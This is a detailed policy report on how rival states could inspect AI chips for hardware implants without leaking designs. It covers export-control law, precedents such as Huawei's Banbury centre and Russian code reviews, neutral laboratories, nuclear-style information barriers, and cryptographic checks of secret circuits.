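An American company would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the engineer has come to report to Beijing. If the report contains pictures, measurements or an account of how a circuit works, sending it would be a reexport of technology, and officials would review any licence application with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2016 that people can also be liable if they make technology available knowing that someone else will release it unlawfully. Separate rules on military and intelligence users might also apply to the ministry. A report stating only that the engineer found no unexplained circuits would be much safer.

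The law protecting chip layouts should permit the analysis. Whether the analysis violates trade secret law would depend mainly on the confidentiality agreement, since the chip was not bought on the open market. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to assist intelligence work, so the engineer's promise of secrecy might conflict with a legal duty in China. The American company would find it very hard to enforce that promise there.

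If the engineer reads the RTL instead, a release has almost certainly occurred, because the engineer reads it to understand the design. The exemption has the same wording for RTL as for pictures, even though RTL is much easier to reuse. The engineer could not claim to have reverse engineered a product, and the company would need its suppliers' consent. If the RTL included encryption circuits, the encryption controls could require a separate licence. Keeping the design out of the report would also be harder, because explaining why a block is safe often requires describing how it works.

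The company is in the strongest legal position if the machine displays only "pass". That result contains nothing needed to develop or produce a chip, and the 2016 rulemaking supports the view that data sealed inside the machine is not released. But someone still has to load the design file. Sending it to the laboratory in encrypted form isn't an export if the file is unclassified, the encryption meets the required standard and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists decryption keys and passwords as access information, and knowingly handing them over so that someone can open the file without a required licence breaks the rules. The company could keep the keys and run the machine itself, but then the Chinese side would have to trust a machine that its rival controls.

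A "fail" is more difficult, because the engineer will want to see what caused it. A picture of the spot might reveal only a few gates, but it could still count as a release. The two governments could agree beforehand on a licence for a fixed number of small pictures. Otherwise the American company might have to wait for a licence before it could answer an accusation of cheating.

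## Records of outside design review by governments and independent laboratories

Companies have shown source code to suspicious foreign governments since at least the 1990s, usually in return for permission to sell. Independent laboratories also read secret designs, mostly for bank cards, passports and data-centre equipment. Most government reviews covered software, but much of the experience also applies to RTL, which is source code too.

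A flaw in a chip's circuits often remains until someone replaces the chip, whereas a software company can send its customers a fix. A rival who learns of a chip flaw during a review can therefore use it for longer than a software flaw.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The best-documented case is in England. In 2010, Huawei agreed with the British government to set up a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers would look for security problems in the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei owns the centre through a subsidiary, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has the final say on which products the centre examines. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, 39 people worked there at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year.

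Permanent staff need the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The check typically takes six months, and new recruits work under escort until they pass. One recruit failed in 2018 and had to leave. Staff can do the core work only inside the secure building, which British security officials and Huawei's headquarters approved.

The government added an oversight board in 2014, after a parliamentary committee reviewed the arrangement. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Telephone companies also had seats but had to leave any discussion in which they had a commercial interest. The board worked by consensus, though GCHQ could settle any disagreement. Members could not copy or disclose what they received without the owner's written consent, unless a court order or another legal duty required it.

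Each year, auditors from the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre's work. They found that hardware had arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests in 2020, a problem they had also noted in earlier years. The board decided that the delays had done no harm. A rival inspecting the hardware would be more likely to see such delays as obstruction.

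No leak of Huawei's designs from the centre seems to have come to light. This is fairly good evidence that the rules worked, because a senior Huawei executive sat on the board and would have had every reason to complain about a leak. But Britain had no large maker of mobile network equipment that could have used the designs, whereas State B has its own chip industry.

GCHQ was probably a bigger risk to Huawei, since it breaks into networks as well as protecting them. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and operators outside Britain used similar equipment. No public evidence shows that GCHQ exploited any of these flaws, but outsiders would probably not find out if it had. A chip inspection creates the same temptation, because B's engineers may find an accidental flaw that would let B's spies into A's data centres.

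British officials chose to publish some facts about Huawei's code. They disclosed that the software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and printed examples of code that gave an unsafe command the name of a safe one. They said they needed this detail to explain why they had lowered their confidence in Huawei's products. The disclosures embarrassed the company but gave competitors nothing useful to copy. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said it took the concerns very seriously. The following year's findings included a flaw "of national significance". ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* said Huawei fixed the flaw before anyone could exploit it.

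The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, not the Chinese state. An inspector looking for implants would have the same difficulty telling sabotage from carelessness, so B might find dozens of faults in A's design without being able to say whether any were deliberate.

### Matching the code to the product

The engineers in Banbury read source code, but the network equipment ran binaries, the machine-readable files compiled from source code. Unless reviewers can rebuild a matching binary, they can't rule out that the company shipped software built from different code.

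In 2018, Huawei offered four products for this test. The centre found leftovers from earlier work on the computers used to build the software, and some of the tools did not always produce the same output from the same source. One product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's requirement. It promised to do the same for all the network equipment it sold in Britain from that December.

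B would have the same trouble matching RTL to a layout, and would then have to match that layout to the silicon. A software reviewer can compare two files in seconds and check the file on every machine, whereas B can check only the samples it destroys. Each failed match would give B a reason to ask for more files, so A has a practical reason to record its tools and settings exactly and to confirm that it can reproduce its own layout before any inspector arrives.

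### How sanctions disrupted the centre

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, and the centre became less productive. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this the only way to keep the centre running.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre feared that further American restrictions would prevent it from vouching for some of Huawei's newer products. In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, and it later sent telephone companies legal notices with interim deadlines.

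The centre still seems to exist. Its company filed accounts for 2024 and a routine statement in December 2025, according to *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a page on the company-data website CorpSignals. But the government has published no annual report on the centre since 2021, which City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* attributes to a minister's decision. In June 2024, TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the board's work had ended. Outsiders therefore have no recent evidence of how well the arrangement protects either side.

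### Source-code reviews for Russia

Russia's security service, the FSB, and a defence agency called FSTEC required reviews before products such as firewalls and antivirus software could be sold in the country, officially to make sure that foreign spies had not hidden backdoors in them. Fortune's *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), a Reuters investigation, counted 13 Western products that FSTEC approved after source-code reviews between 1996 and 2013, and 28 reviews in the following three years. Private testing companies, several with links to the Russian military, did much of the reviewing. The table shows each Western company's arrangements, as described by the company or by people familiar with them.

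| Company | Where reviewers saw the code | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Secure premises under IBM's control | The testing company began under an institute of the Defence Ministry |
| SAP | A secure SAP site in Germany | Reviewers could test the code as well as read it |
| McAfee | Its own premises in the United States | Certified testing laboratories did the work |
| Cisco | Independent laboratories that it trusted | Small parts of the code only, after Cisco had checked them for flaws a hacker could use |
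| Symantec | Nowhere, after it changed its policy in 2016 | It objected to the laboratory's links with the Russian state |

An owner that controls the review room can stop reviewers from copying code but not from noticing flaws. American officials suspected that Russia was looking for flaws to exploit. They had more reason to worry after Reuters found that Echelon, a Moscow testing company, had reviewed the ArcSight software for FSTEC. Fortune (2017) reported that the Pentagon used ArcSight to guard its own networks.

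None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could name a hack that a review had made possible. This is weak reassurance, because hackers rarely reveal how they learned of a flaw. Still, after about 40 reviews, no one had shown that the reviews caused the harm people feared.

Because of that fear, Symantec stopped using any laboratory that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of its income from government-required tests, although it did not believe Russia had tried to hack its products. Without the reviews, Symantec could not get approval for some of its business products and was left with very little business in Russia. Echelon's chief executive insisted that his company was private and independent.

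Its rule about income would be worth copying, because a laboratory that depends on income from one government's tests has a strong reason to please that government, even if nobody gives it orders.

### Reviews in China

China has asked for source code too. In 2015, IBM confirmed that it let Chinese officials view some of its code in a secure room, and in 2016 Apple's top lawyer told the US Congress that Apple had refused similar requests.

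In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative alleged that Chinese regulators demanded more technical detail than they needed before approving products and investments. It also alleged that the expert panels who read this material could include people with links to rival Chinese companies. Many of the companies that complained stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, so outsiders cannot check most of the examples.

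In a white paper that September, China's government rejected the charge, saying that foreign companies had shared technology through voluntary contracts and that no policy forced them to.

China did change its rules, however. Its Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, forbids officials to use administrative powers to force technology transfers. In a trade agreement with the United States that month, China promised to request no more information than it needed and to keep the material from outside experts who compete with the owner or have a financial interest in the result. These promises show that both governments could accept such limits in writing, though they do not prove that anyone had leaked secrets. The same wording could go into an agreement on chip inspections, but it would need to cover officials as well, because a ministry can brief its own chip industry without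 any outside expert.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China sought assurance about a rival's chip when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. TRT World reported that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The United States had reversed a ban on exporting the chip only weeks earlier, according to Fast Company's *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

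The regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and "relevant proof materials", according to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). It did not say publicly what would count as proof. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). The following week it also denied that they contained kill switches, according to *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025). Neither side published technical evidence that would let an outsider judge the claims.

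Nvidia had no easy way to prove its denial. It could have offered the H20's design files, but those would have been valuable to Chinese chip designers. Sharing the files for its most powerful chips would also have required an export licence, which American officials normally refuse. Chinese laboratories could buy an H20 and take it apart, but without a reference to compare it with, they would have had to recover and understand the whole design.

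Journalists reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, and in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published finding from the regulator on the backdoors and no public account of what Nvidia handed over.

A dispute like this could easily recur under an AI agreement, because a circuit that records a chip's work and reports it to another state resembles the tracking functions the Chinese regulator objected to. The owner of the data centre would want to know what the circuit could report, so both sides might need to inspect it.

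### Laboratories that certify smartcard chips

Makers of chips for bank cards and passports routinely show their designs to outside laboratories under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The maker pays a licensed laboratory to examine the chip. A government body, such as Germany's information security agency, then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Laboratories must also be accredited to a general testing standard that covers competence and impartiality.

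The standard has seven assurance levels. From the fourth level up, the maker must give the laboratory access to the actual design of the security functions, which for a chip can mean RTL or layout data. The maker must also show how this material corresponds to the higher-level design description, for a sample of it at the fourth and fifth levels and for all of it at the sixth and seventh. Makers usually seek the fifth or sixth level for smartcard chips. The laboratory also attacks sample chips, which can include delayering them, and visits the design and manufacturing sites to check locks, networks and staff procedures.

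Even companies from rival states use this system. Chinese makers of smartcard chips, including Tongxin Microelectronics, have obtained certificates through the Dutch scheme. No leak of a chip design from one of these laboratories seems to be publicly known. A laboratory would lose its customers if a leak became known, so it has a strong reason to be careful but also a reason to keep quiet about a mistake.

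The laboratories have a weaker record of finding problems. In 2017, researchers discovered that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for about five years. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab found another weakness in Infineon's chips that had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 high-level evaluations. Both were apparently honest mistakes, in small chips whose maker cooperated fully. An implant that a designer deliberately hid in a huge AI chip would be harder to find.

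Governments place limited trust in one another's certificates. About 30 countries belong to the main recognition agreement, but since 2014 it has generally covered only certificates at the two lowest levels and those based on some jointly written product requirements. European countries accept one another's smartcard certificates at the highest levels. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the main agreement. Because even allies don't automatically accept deep evaluations from one another's laboratories, a certificate alone is unlikely to satisfy State B.

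### Short public reports and the 2026 US testing rule

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a lighter scheme called SAFE in 2023. A security company from an approved list reads the source code of a device's firmware, the software built into hardware. The manufacturer receives the full findings, and the public gets a short signed report that identifies the exact version reviewed and lists any remaining problems with severity scores.

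The report includes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the firmware file. If anyone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, so a buyer can check that a device runs the reviewed version without seeing the code. No one can calculate the hash of a piece of silicon, so for circuits a hash would only identify the layout file the reviewers had read. It would still stop A from showing one file to the people who read the design and another to the people who photograph the chips.

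The United States now requires outside testing for some of the chips it sells to China, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and covers chips such as Nvidia's H200. Exporters who want their licence application reviewed case by case, rather than likely refused, must have a third-party laboratory check every shipment, though the laboratory can choose a representative sample.

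The testing has to confirm the capabilities and functions that the exporter described, including processing performance, memory capacity and the speed of the connections to memory and to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule does not mention a search for hidden circuits. A laboratory could make all the measurements the rule lists from outside the chip, without learning anything about the design.

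The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. No Chinese company may control it. The bureau can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason. The rule makes the laboratory independent of the seller and the buyer but not of the American government, which suits a government that wants to limit what China receives but would do little to reassure a Chinese buyer who feared an American backdoor.

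### Where a laboratory between rivals could work

In the Russian reviews, Western companies often controlled the room, which protected their files. If the inspected country controlled the room under an AI agreement, the inspecting country would worry that its rival had tampered with the microscopes or the computers. If the inspecting country controlled the room, the inspected country would worry about hidden copies. A laboratory in a third country avoids both problems only if the host cannot easily interfere either.

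The host would have to promise not to search the laboratory's premises or seize anything there. Its courts would have to give up the power to demand the laboratory's records, which the confidentiality rule for the Huawei board left intact. The experience in Banbury also suggests that A, B and the host should exempt the laboratory from sanctions from the start. Otherwise a trade dispute could cut off its equipment during an inspection.

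A could keep its RTL on its own premises, as states can with sensitive design information under IAEA safeguards, and let inspectors read it there on computers that both sides had checked. Only the chips and the reference for comparing them would have to leave.

There may be no neutral country with the right equipment. Companies in the United States, Japan and Europe make most of the advanced electron microscopes, and a Chinese government would regard many possible hosts as American allies. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, and its Paul Scherrer Institute has produced record-setting X-ray images. Singapore has chip factories and works closely with both China and the United States. But both countries depend on trade with the great powers and import much of their equipment.

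No country is neutral if that means neither rival can pressure it, but inspectorates in other fields manage without one. The IAEA sends samples to laboratories in several states, using codes to conceal where the samples came from. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention sends samples to at least two laboratories and adds control samples whose contents it already knows.

A chip's origin is usually obvious under a microscope, so codes would do little to hide it. Using two laboratories would help more. If a laboratory in a country friendly to B finds no implant, B has good reason to believe it. If a laboratory in a country friendly to A finds one, A will struggle to dismiss it as a smear. However, a second group of people would see the chip. A could limit this exposure by letting B's preferred laboratory go first and sending chips to the other only if the first reported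 a problem. The laboratory that B finds most convincing is also the one that A would least like to see its design, so strict rules inside the laboratory are needed whichever country is chosen.

Control samples would also help. A trusted third party could plant changes in the reference file, as the Bochum red team did, without telling the laboratory where they are. A laboratory that missed too many would have to repeat the work. Staff who wanted to conceal a real mismatch would risk concealing a planted one and getting caught. This safeguard fails if A has inserted an implant and secretly tells a staff member where to find it, which is one reason for B to have its own people in the room.

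### Staff, samples and pictures

At the Huawei centre in Banbury, one government vetted everyone, which no rival would accept. A mixed laboratory could have operators from third countries and an equal number of observers from each rival country. Each side would be able to reject individuals, and nobody would handle samples or pictures alone. Anyone who works for a chip company, or gets most of their income from work that depends on one side's government, should be ineligible. Recruitment would be difficult, since the Huawei centre had trouble finding specialists who could pass one country's checks and these candidates would have to pass two.

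B should choose the chips at random from A's data centres, and both sides should seal them for the journey. The laboratory could keep a few untouched chips from the same batch in a safe that needs a key from each side. If a dispute arose after an inspection had destroyed the first samples, the laboratory could open one of these spare chips. This would not settle every dispute, because someone might have altered only some of the chips.

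Pictures are harder to manage. A wants the laboratory to delete them quickly, since better software may extract more from them later, but they may be the only evidence of a chip that no longer exists. A reasonable compromise would be to keep small pictures of disputed places and delete the rest once both sides accept the result. Until then, the files could stay encrypted on computers without a network connection, with A and B each holding half of the key. Machines that hide most of the images from staff would reduce the problem further.

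### What staff remember

No rule can make people forget what they have seen. How much this matters depends mainly on whether they looked at pictures or read RTL.

Nobody could memorise even a small part of a layout with millions of cells. An operator might remember the general floor plan, but that matters little if the rival can buy the chip. A good idea in RTL, however, can be short enough to remember. An engineer who had read how A's chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units might be able to explain the method to a colleague in an afternoon. If B's intelligence service questioned the engineers every evening for several months, it could probably reconstruct a good deal more.

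A could therefore limit each reviewer to one block and a maximum number of hours. It could begin with the root of trust and the circuits that record the chip's work, which B has most reason to check and which probably contain fewer of A's best ideas about performance. But an implant that spans several blocks might look harmless to everyone who saw only part of it, so at least one person whom both sides trusted would need to see how the blocks fit together.

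American courts already handle a similar problem in patent cases between competing companies. A company's outside experts can read its rival's software or hardware designs, usually on a computer without a network connection and with tight limits on printing. The Silicon Valley federal court's model order bars people who have seen the most sensitive technical material from helping to write related patent applications until two years after the case ends.

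One well-known leak under such rules came from a redaction error, not from anyone's memory. In a case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the terms of Apple's patent licences in an expert's report, and dozens of Samsung employees gained access to it. A judge ordered the law firm to pay costs. The leaked terms were commercial, not technical, but a chip laboratory's reports could expose secrets through the same mistake. A should have time to check every report for secrets before it leaves the building, but should have no power to change the result.

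Staff would also need limits on their later jobs. Two years is probably too short for chips, since a new design can take longer than that to reach the market. It would be better to ban staff from chip design work until the inspected chip's successor is on sale, and to compensate them for lost earnings. A could notice if a former inspector joined one of B's chip companies, but would have little chance of detecting a private conversation, so job limits would make it harder to use inspectors' knowledge openly but be much less effective against a state willing to use it secretly.

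### Settling disputes

GCHQ could settle any disagreement on the Huawei centre's board. Neither A nor B would give the other that power, so they could each appoint one expert to a panel and have those two choose a third. If the laboratory found a mismatch, the panel would first have it photograph the same place on a second chip to rule out dust and damage. If the mismatch remained, A would explain it only to the panel, showing as much of the design as the panel needed.

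The panel should ask whether the circuit could falsify the chip's records or let an outsider control it. If it could, A would have to correct the fault or stop using the chip for work that the agreement covers. The panel should not try to decide whether someone planted the fault on purpose, because British officials could rarely have answered that question about Huawei's code. If A refused to explain the circuit, the panel could call the result unresolved, and B could decide whether to keep accepting records from that type of chip.

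Accidental flaws need a separate rule, because B could use them for spying. The laboratory could give A the details at once and tell B only how the flaw affects the records. B would get the details after A had fixed the flaw or replaced the chips. Until then, B would have to trust the laboratory's description, which would be easier if B's own observer had been present when the laboratory found the flaw. But that observer would also know about the flaw, so A would have to repair it as quickly as it could.

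## Information barriers for imaging results

A machine that inspected a chip without showing anyone the pictures would make a laboratory less dependent on rules for its staff. Nuclear disarmament experts have tried to build similar machines for inspecting warheads. An inspector has to confirm that an object awaiting dismantling is a real warhead, but the owner has to keep the design secret, partly because it could help other states build weapons.

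A common way to protect secrets during an inspection is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

An information barrier can check a warhead by attribute or by template. An attribute check tests for a property that genuine warheads have, such as containing weapons-grade plutonium. It needs no reference object, but a plain lump of plutonium could pass it. A template check would catch the lump because it compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. This works only if the reference is in fact genuine.

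Britain and Norway began developing an attribute barrier in 2007. Plutonium gives off gamma rays that show which isotopes it contains, but a state may want to hide the exact mix in its warheads. The device therefore tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. It is a light, battery-powered unit built from standard commercial parts and connected to a separate detector.

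The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported the first field test, in which inspectors tried two prototypes at a mock dismantling site in Norway in June 2009. At that stage the team was using other materials in place of plutonium. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested the device in 2012 on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

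In a laboratory, the device can now confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom still call it a research tool, because they have not settled how to interpret a "pass" or "fail" when nobody knows what is in the container.

In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later reran the method on plutonium data from the project. They found discrepancies in how it measured the gamma-ray peaks and concluded that its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Most of these researchers worked for Norwegian institutions that had taken part in the project, but outsiders can also examine the method because its algorithm is published. A chip barrier's software should also be public, since a "pass" alone would not reveal an error in the analysis.

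### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An inspection system with an electronic barrier still measures the secret and then has to protect it. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to compare nuclear warheads without recording the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes a simple version with two films. The owner exposes both films in advance to the inverse of the warhead's X-ray-like image and seals them in boxes. The inspector then places the objects in front of the boxes, and radiation passing through each object adds its ordinary image to the inverse one. If the images match, the film comes out an even grey, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. To pass off a fake, the owner would have to prepare a film that suits the fake. But the inspector pairs the films with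 the objects at random, so the owner has a 50% chance of being caught, which rises if they repeat the test.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that uses neutrons. It replaces film with detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The owner loads each detector beforehand with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring the total to the number expected with no object there. The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The team tested one matching pattern and four altered ones, using seven detectors and repeating each test ten times. They could confirm the matching item without learning its pattern and tell significantly different items apart.

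They also worked out the odds of cheating. Suppose there are *n* objects, including a genuine reference, and a mismatched object passes with probability β. A cheating owner then escapes with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

The 1/*n* comes from the owner's best strategy, which is to fake everything except the reference and prepare matching detectors for all the fakes. This works if the inspector happens to put the one genuine set of detectors with the reference. With ten objects and β at 0.1, the owner has a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection, and further tests reduce that chance.

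If the owner cheats, the result is no longer blank and may show part of a secret design. Philippe and colleagues regard this risk as a deterrent.

Nobody seems to have tried the method on a chip, and it would be hard to adapt. Each detector in the experiment collected about 1,191 bubbles, and a count of that size varies by about 3 per cent by chance. That variation would hide a pair of swapped cells unless each detector covered only a few cells. The owner would also have to align the inverse image with the chip to within nanometres. An electronic barrier looks more practical for chips, though both sides would have to trust the electronics.

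### A sealed comparison for chips

No one seems to have published a design for an information barrier around chip images. The closest suggestion is in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on protected areas inside processors. It notes that imaging methods that destroy the chip need a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which the inspector picks some chips at random to destroy and the owner uses the others. The scheme below combines that idea with the template method to illustrate how a barrier might work.

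1. State A commits to a reference. It adds a long random number to its layout file, calculates a hash of the two together, and gives the hash to State B.
2. B picks chips at random, and both sides seal them.
3. A loads the layout file and the random number into a sealed machine, which checks them against the hash.
4. The machine photographs the chips and compares them with the file.
5. A display shows only the result that A and B agreed on.
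6. Both sides watch as A destroys the machine's memory.

A must commit to a file before seeing which chips B has picked, because otherwise it could write a file to suit them. The hash stops A from swapping the file later, and the random number stops B from testing guesses about the file's contents. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, call these two properties binding and hiding.

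Each side might distrust a hash function that the other designed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which presents a prototype for tracking warheads with similar commitments, addresses this by combining hash functions, including GOST, a Russian standard.

The number of samples B needs depends on how many chips A might have altered. If A altered one chip in ten, 30 random samples would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If A altered one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and B would need about 300 samples to raise it to 95 per cent. Photographing just the cell layer of 300 one-centimetre-square chips would take about 125 years of microscope time at the pace of the Bochum microscope, so B would probably have to photograph fewer samples or smaller areas.

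Because B never sees the file, A can load the full layout, including the wiring, instead of the kind of redacted version that Puschner and colleagues released. The machine could then check the wiring, which Puschner's team did not do. But A would lose much more if the machine leaked. If A is cautious, it might start with the redacted file and load the wiring only for the root of trust and the circuits that record the chip's work.

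Photographing a chip without seeing the pictures will also be difficult, because skilled operators normally watch them to choose microscope settings and decide when to stop removing material. The laboratory could practise on a non-sensitive test chip from the same factory process and then reuse the settings. During the real inspection, the machine could show the operator a sharpness score instead of the picture. Nobody seems to have shown that this would work well enough on a modern chip.

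### Noise and false alarms

The machine can't just hash its pictures and compare the result with a hash from A, because changing a single bit of a file changes the whole hash, and no two microscope pictures are identical. Dust, focus and electrical noise vary even when the cells are the same. The Bochum pictures were also slightly distorted, so Puschner and colleagues had to correct the perspective before the outlines from the design file would fit. Hashing a list of the cells that the software recognised would avoid these differences only if the software never made a mistake.

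The machine therefore has to accept a picture that is close enough to the reference, and the two sides have to agree on how close. A loose limit lets some swapped cells through, while a strict one flags unaltered cells that have a speck of dust on them.

On the 28 nm chip, the 2023 software flagged seven real changes and 360 untouched cells, out of 1,467,851 cells. If any flag meant "fail", this chip would have failed even without the planted changes. To average less than one false alarm on a chip of that size, the software's false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 360. At the 2023 rate, the software would raise about 490,000 false alarms on a chip with two billion gates.

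The machine could instead show people only pictures of the flagged cells. On the 28 nm chip they would see 367 cells, or about 0.025 per cent of the total. If these were of average size, they would together fill a square 16 micrometres wide. If the machine used the 2026 software for swapped cells and the 2023 software for added ones, people would see 118 cells, or 0.008 per cent, including all ten real changes.

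These percentages slightly understate the loss. A picture of one cell shows what every copy of it looks like, so a few hundred pictures could reveal a good part of the cell library. The pictures might also need to include neighbouring cells for context. B would still be very far from having the netlist, because it would not see how the cells connect.

Checking a second chip can remove most false alarms without showing anyone a picture, because dust is unlikely to land on the same cell on both chips. If the false alarms on two chips were independent, an average of 0.09 would fall on the same cell in both, and more than nine in ten clean pairs would pass outright. For two billion gates, an average of about 120 false alarms would coincide on two chips, but only 0.03 on three.

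Real results would be worse than this, since some causes of false alarms, such as cells that look alike, recur on every chip. The method also misses an implant that A put into only one of the chips. If the software misses half of all swaps at random, as it did on the 28 nm chip, it will catch only a quarter of them on both chips. B might therefore prefer to see a few more pictures.

### Repeated and chosen questions

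Each new inspection would expose a different set of cells because the dust would fall in different places. After 100 inspections of the 28 nm chip, B would have seen about 2.5 per cent of its cells. B would need almost 2,800 inspections to see half of them, so repeated inspections alone would reveal the design slowly.

B could learn far more if it could load its own reference file and receive a list of mismatched cells. It could label every cell as the same type of buffer, and the list would show which cells were something else. One run for each type in the library would identify every cell on the chip. If the machine still held the pictures, each run would take only a few hours of computing. If the machine reported only "pass" or "fail" for the whole chip, the same method would take millions of runs.

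A should therefore insist that its committed file is the only reference, that the match threshold stays fixed, and that the machine compares each chip only once. The agreement should also cap the number of pictures. To test the machine, the software could plant changes at random places in its own copy of the file and report only how many it found. If B chose the places, it could ask for thousands of "tests" and collect a picture from each.

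### Cryptographic checks of the design

A barrier of this kind compares a chip with a file. B also needs to know that the file can be trusted. Cryptographers have tried to check secret circuits without revealing them to the other side, but most of this research is about companies that sell circuit blocks to buyers who want to test them before paying.

One approach is to run the circuit on test inputs. In *Pythia*, Mouris and Tsoutsos used zero-knowledge proofs to let a seller prove how a hidden netlist behaves. In *MPℓ◦C*, Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos used secure computation, in which two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The seller supplies the key to a locked netlist and the buyer supplies the test inputs. This second method is fast, but the buyer receives the locked netlist, which would give State B most of the circuit's structure. Test inputs are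 also unlikely to trigger an implant.

In *zk-Sherlock*, Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos looked for the trigger itself. Most gates switch between 0 and 1 after a few different inputs, but a gate in a trigger may almost never switch. Their program simulates the secret circuit and proves whether every gate has switched at least once. In eight clean circuits, 32 sets of random inputs were enough to make every gate switch. The program also detected the implants placed in five circuits. In the smallest of these, the test inputs had about a 6 per cent chance of setting off the trigger, which would have made the trigger's gate look normal.

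These circuits were small. A large chip has legitimate gates that seldom switch, such as those that handle rare errors, and they would cause false alarms. An implant with no trigger would go undetected. For example, the swapped cells in the Ibex processor switch just as the originals did but give the opposite output.

Formal methods are more thorough because they cover every possible input. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) shows how a buyer can check secret RTL against a rule, such as "this password check can't be bypassed". *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) shows how a seller can prove that a secret circuit does exactly what a public specification requires. Berrang and colleagues prove properties of a secret system that hold over unlimited time, for instance that it never gets stuck waiting. They tested their method on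 models of communication protocols and a scheduling program, not on chip designs.

The table lists some of the largest or hardest cases. AES is a widely used cipher, and its S-box replaces one byte with another.

| Method | Case | Time | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MPℓ◦C* | AES circuit of about 250,000 gates, on test inputs | 0.67 seconds if both sides follow the rules; 53.8 seconds with protection against cheating | The locked netlist |
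| Liu and colleagues | Memory controller, 1,786 lines of RTL | About 37 days whole; about 5 minutes with irrelevant logic removed | Names of some signals; for the faster version, the seller also learns which signal the buyer is checking |
| Shen and colleagues | AES S-box | 83 minutes; 29 minutes with a faster method | Number of gates; the faster method also reveals part of the proof's structure |
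| Berrang and colleagues | Models with about 4,000 states, or 2 million if written as simple linear rules | Up to 2 hours | The specification and a certificate, which may themselves reveal the design |

Liu and colleagues checked the memory controller in 37.9 seconds without cryptography, and adding it made the check about 84,000 times slower. Removing irrelevant logic made the check practical again, but this works best when a rule depends on a small part of the design. The check also covered only one tick of the chip's clock, and none of the checks on their 13 designs went beyond seven, so an implant that waits for a million ticks would not show up. Liu and colleagues also assume that both sides follow the protocol, which would be dangerous between rivals because A could enter a clean design.

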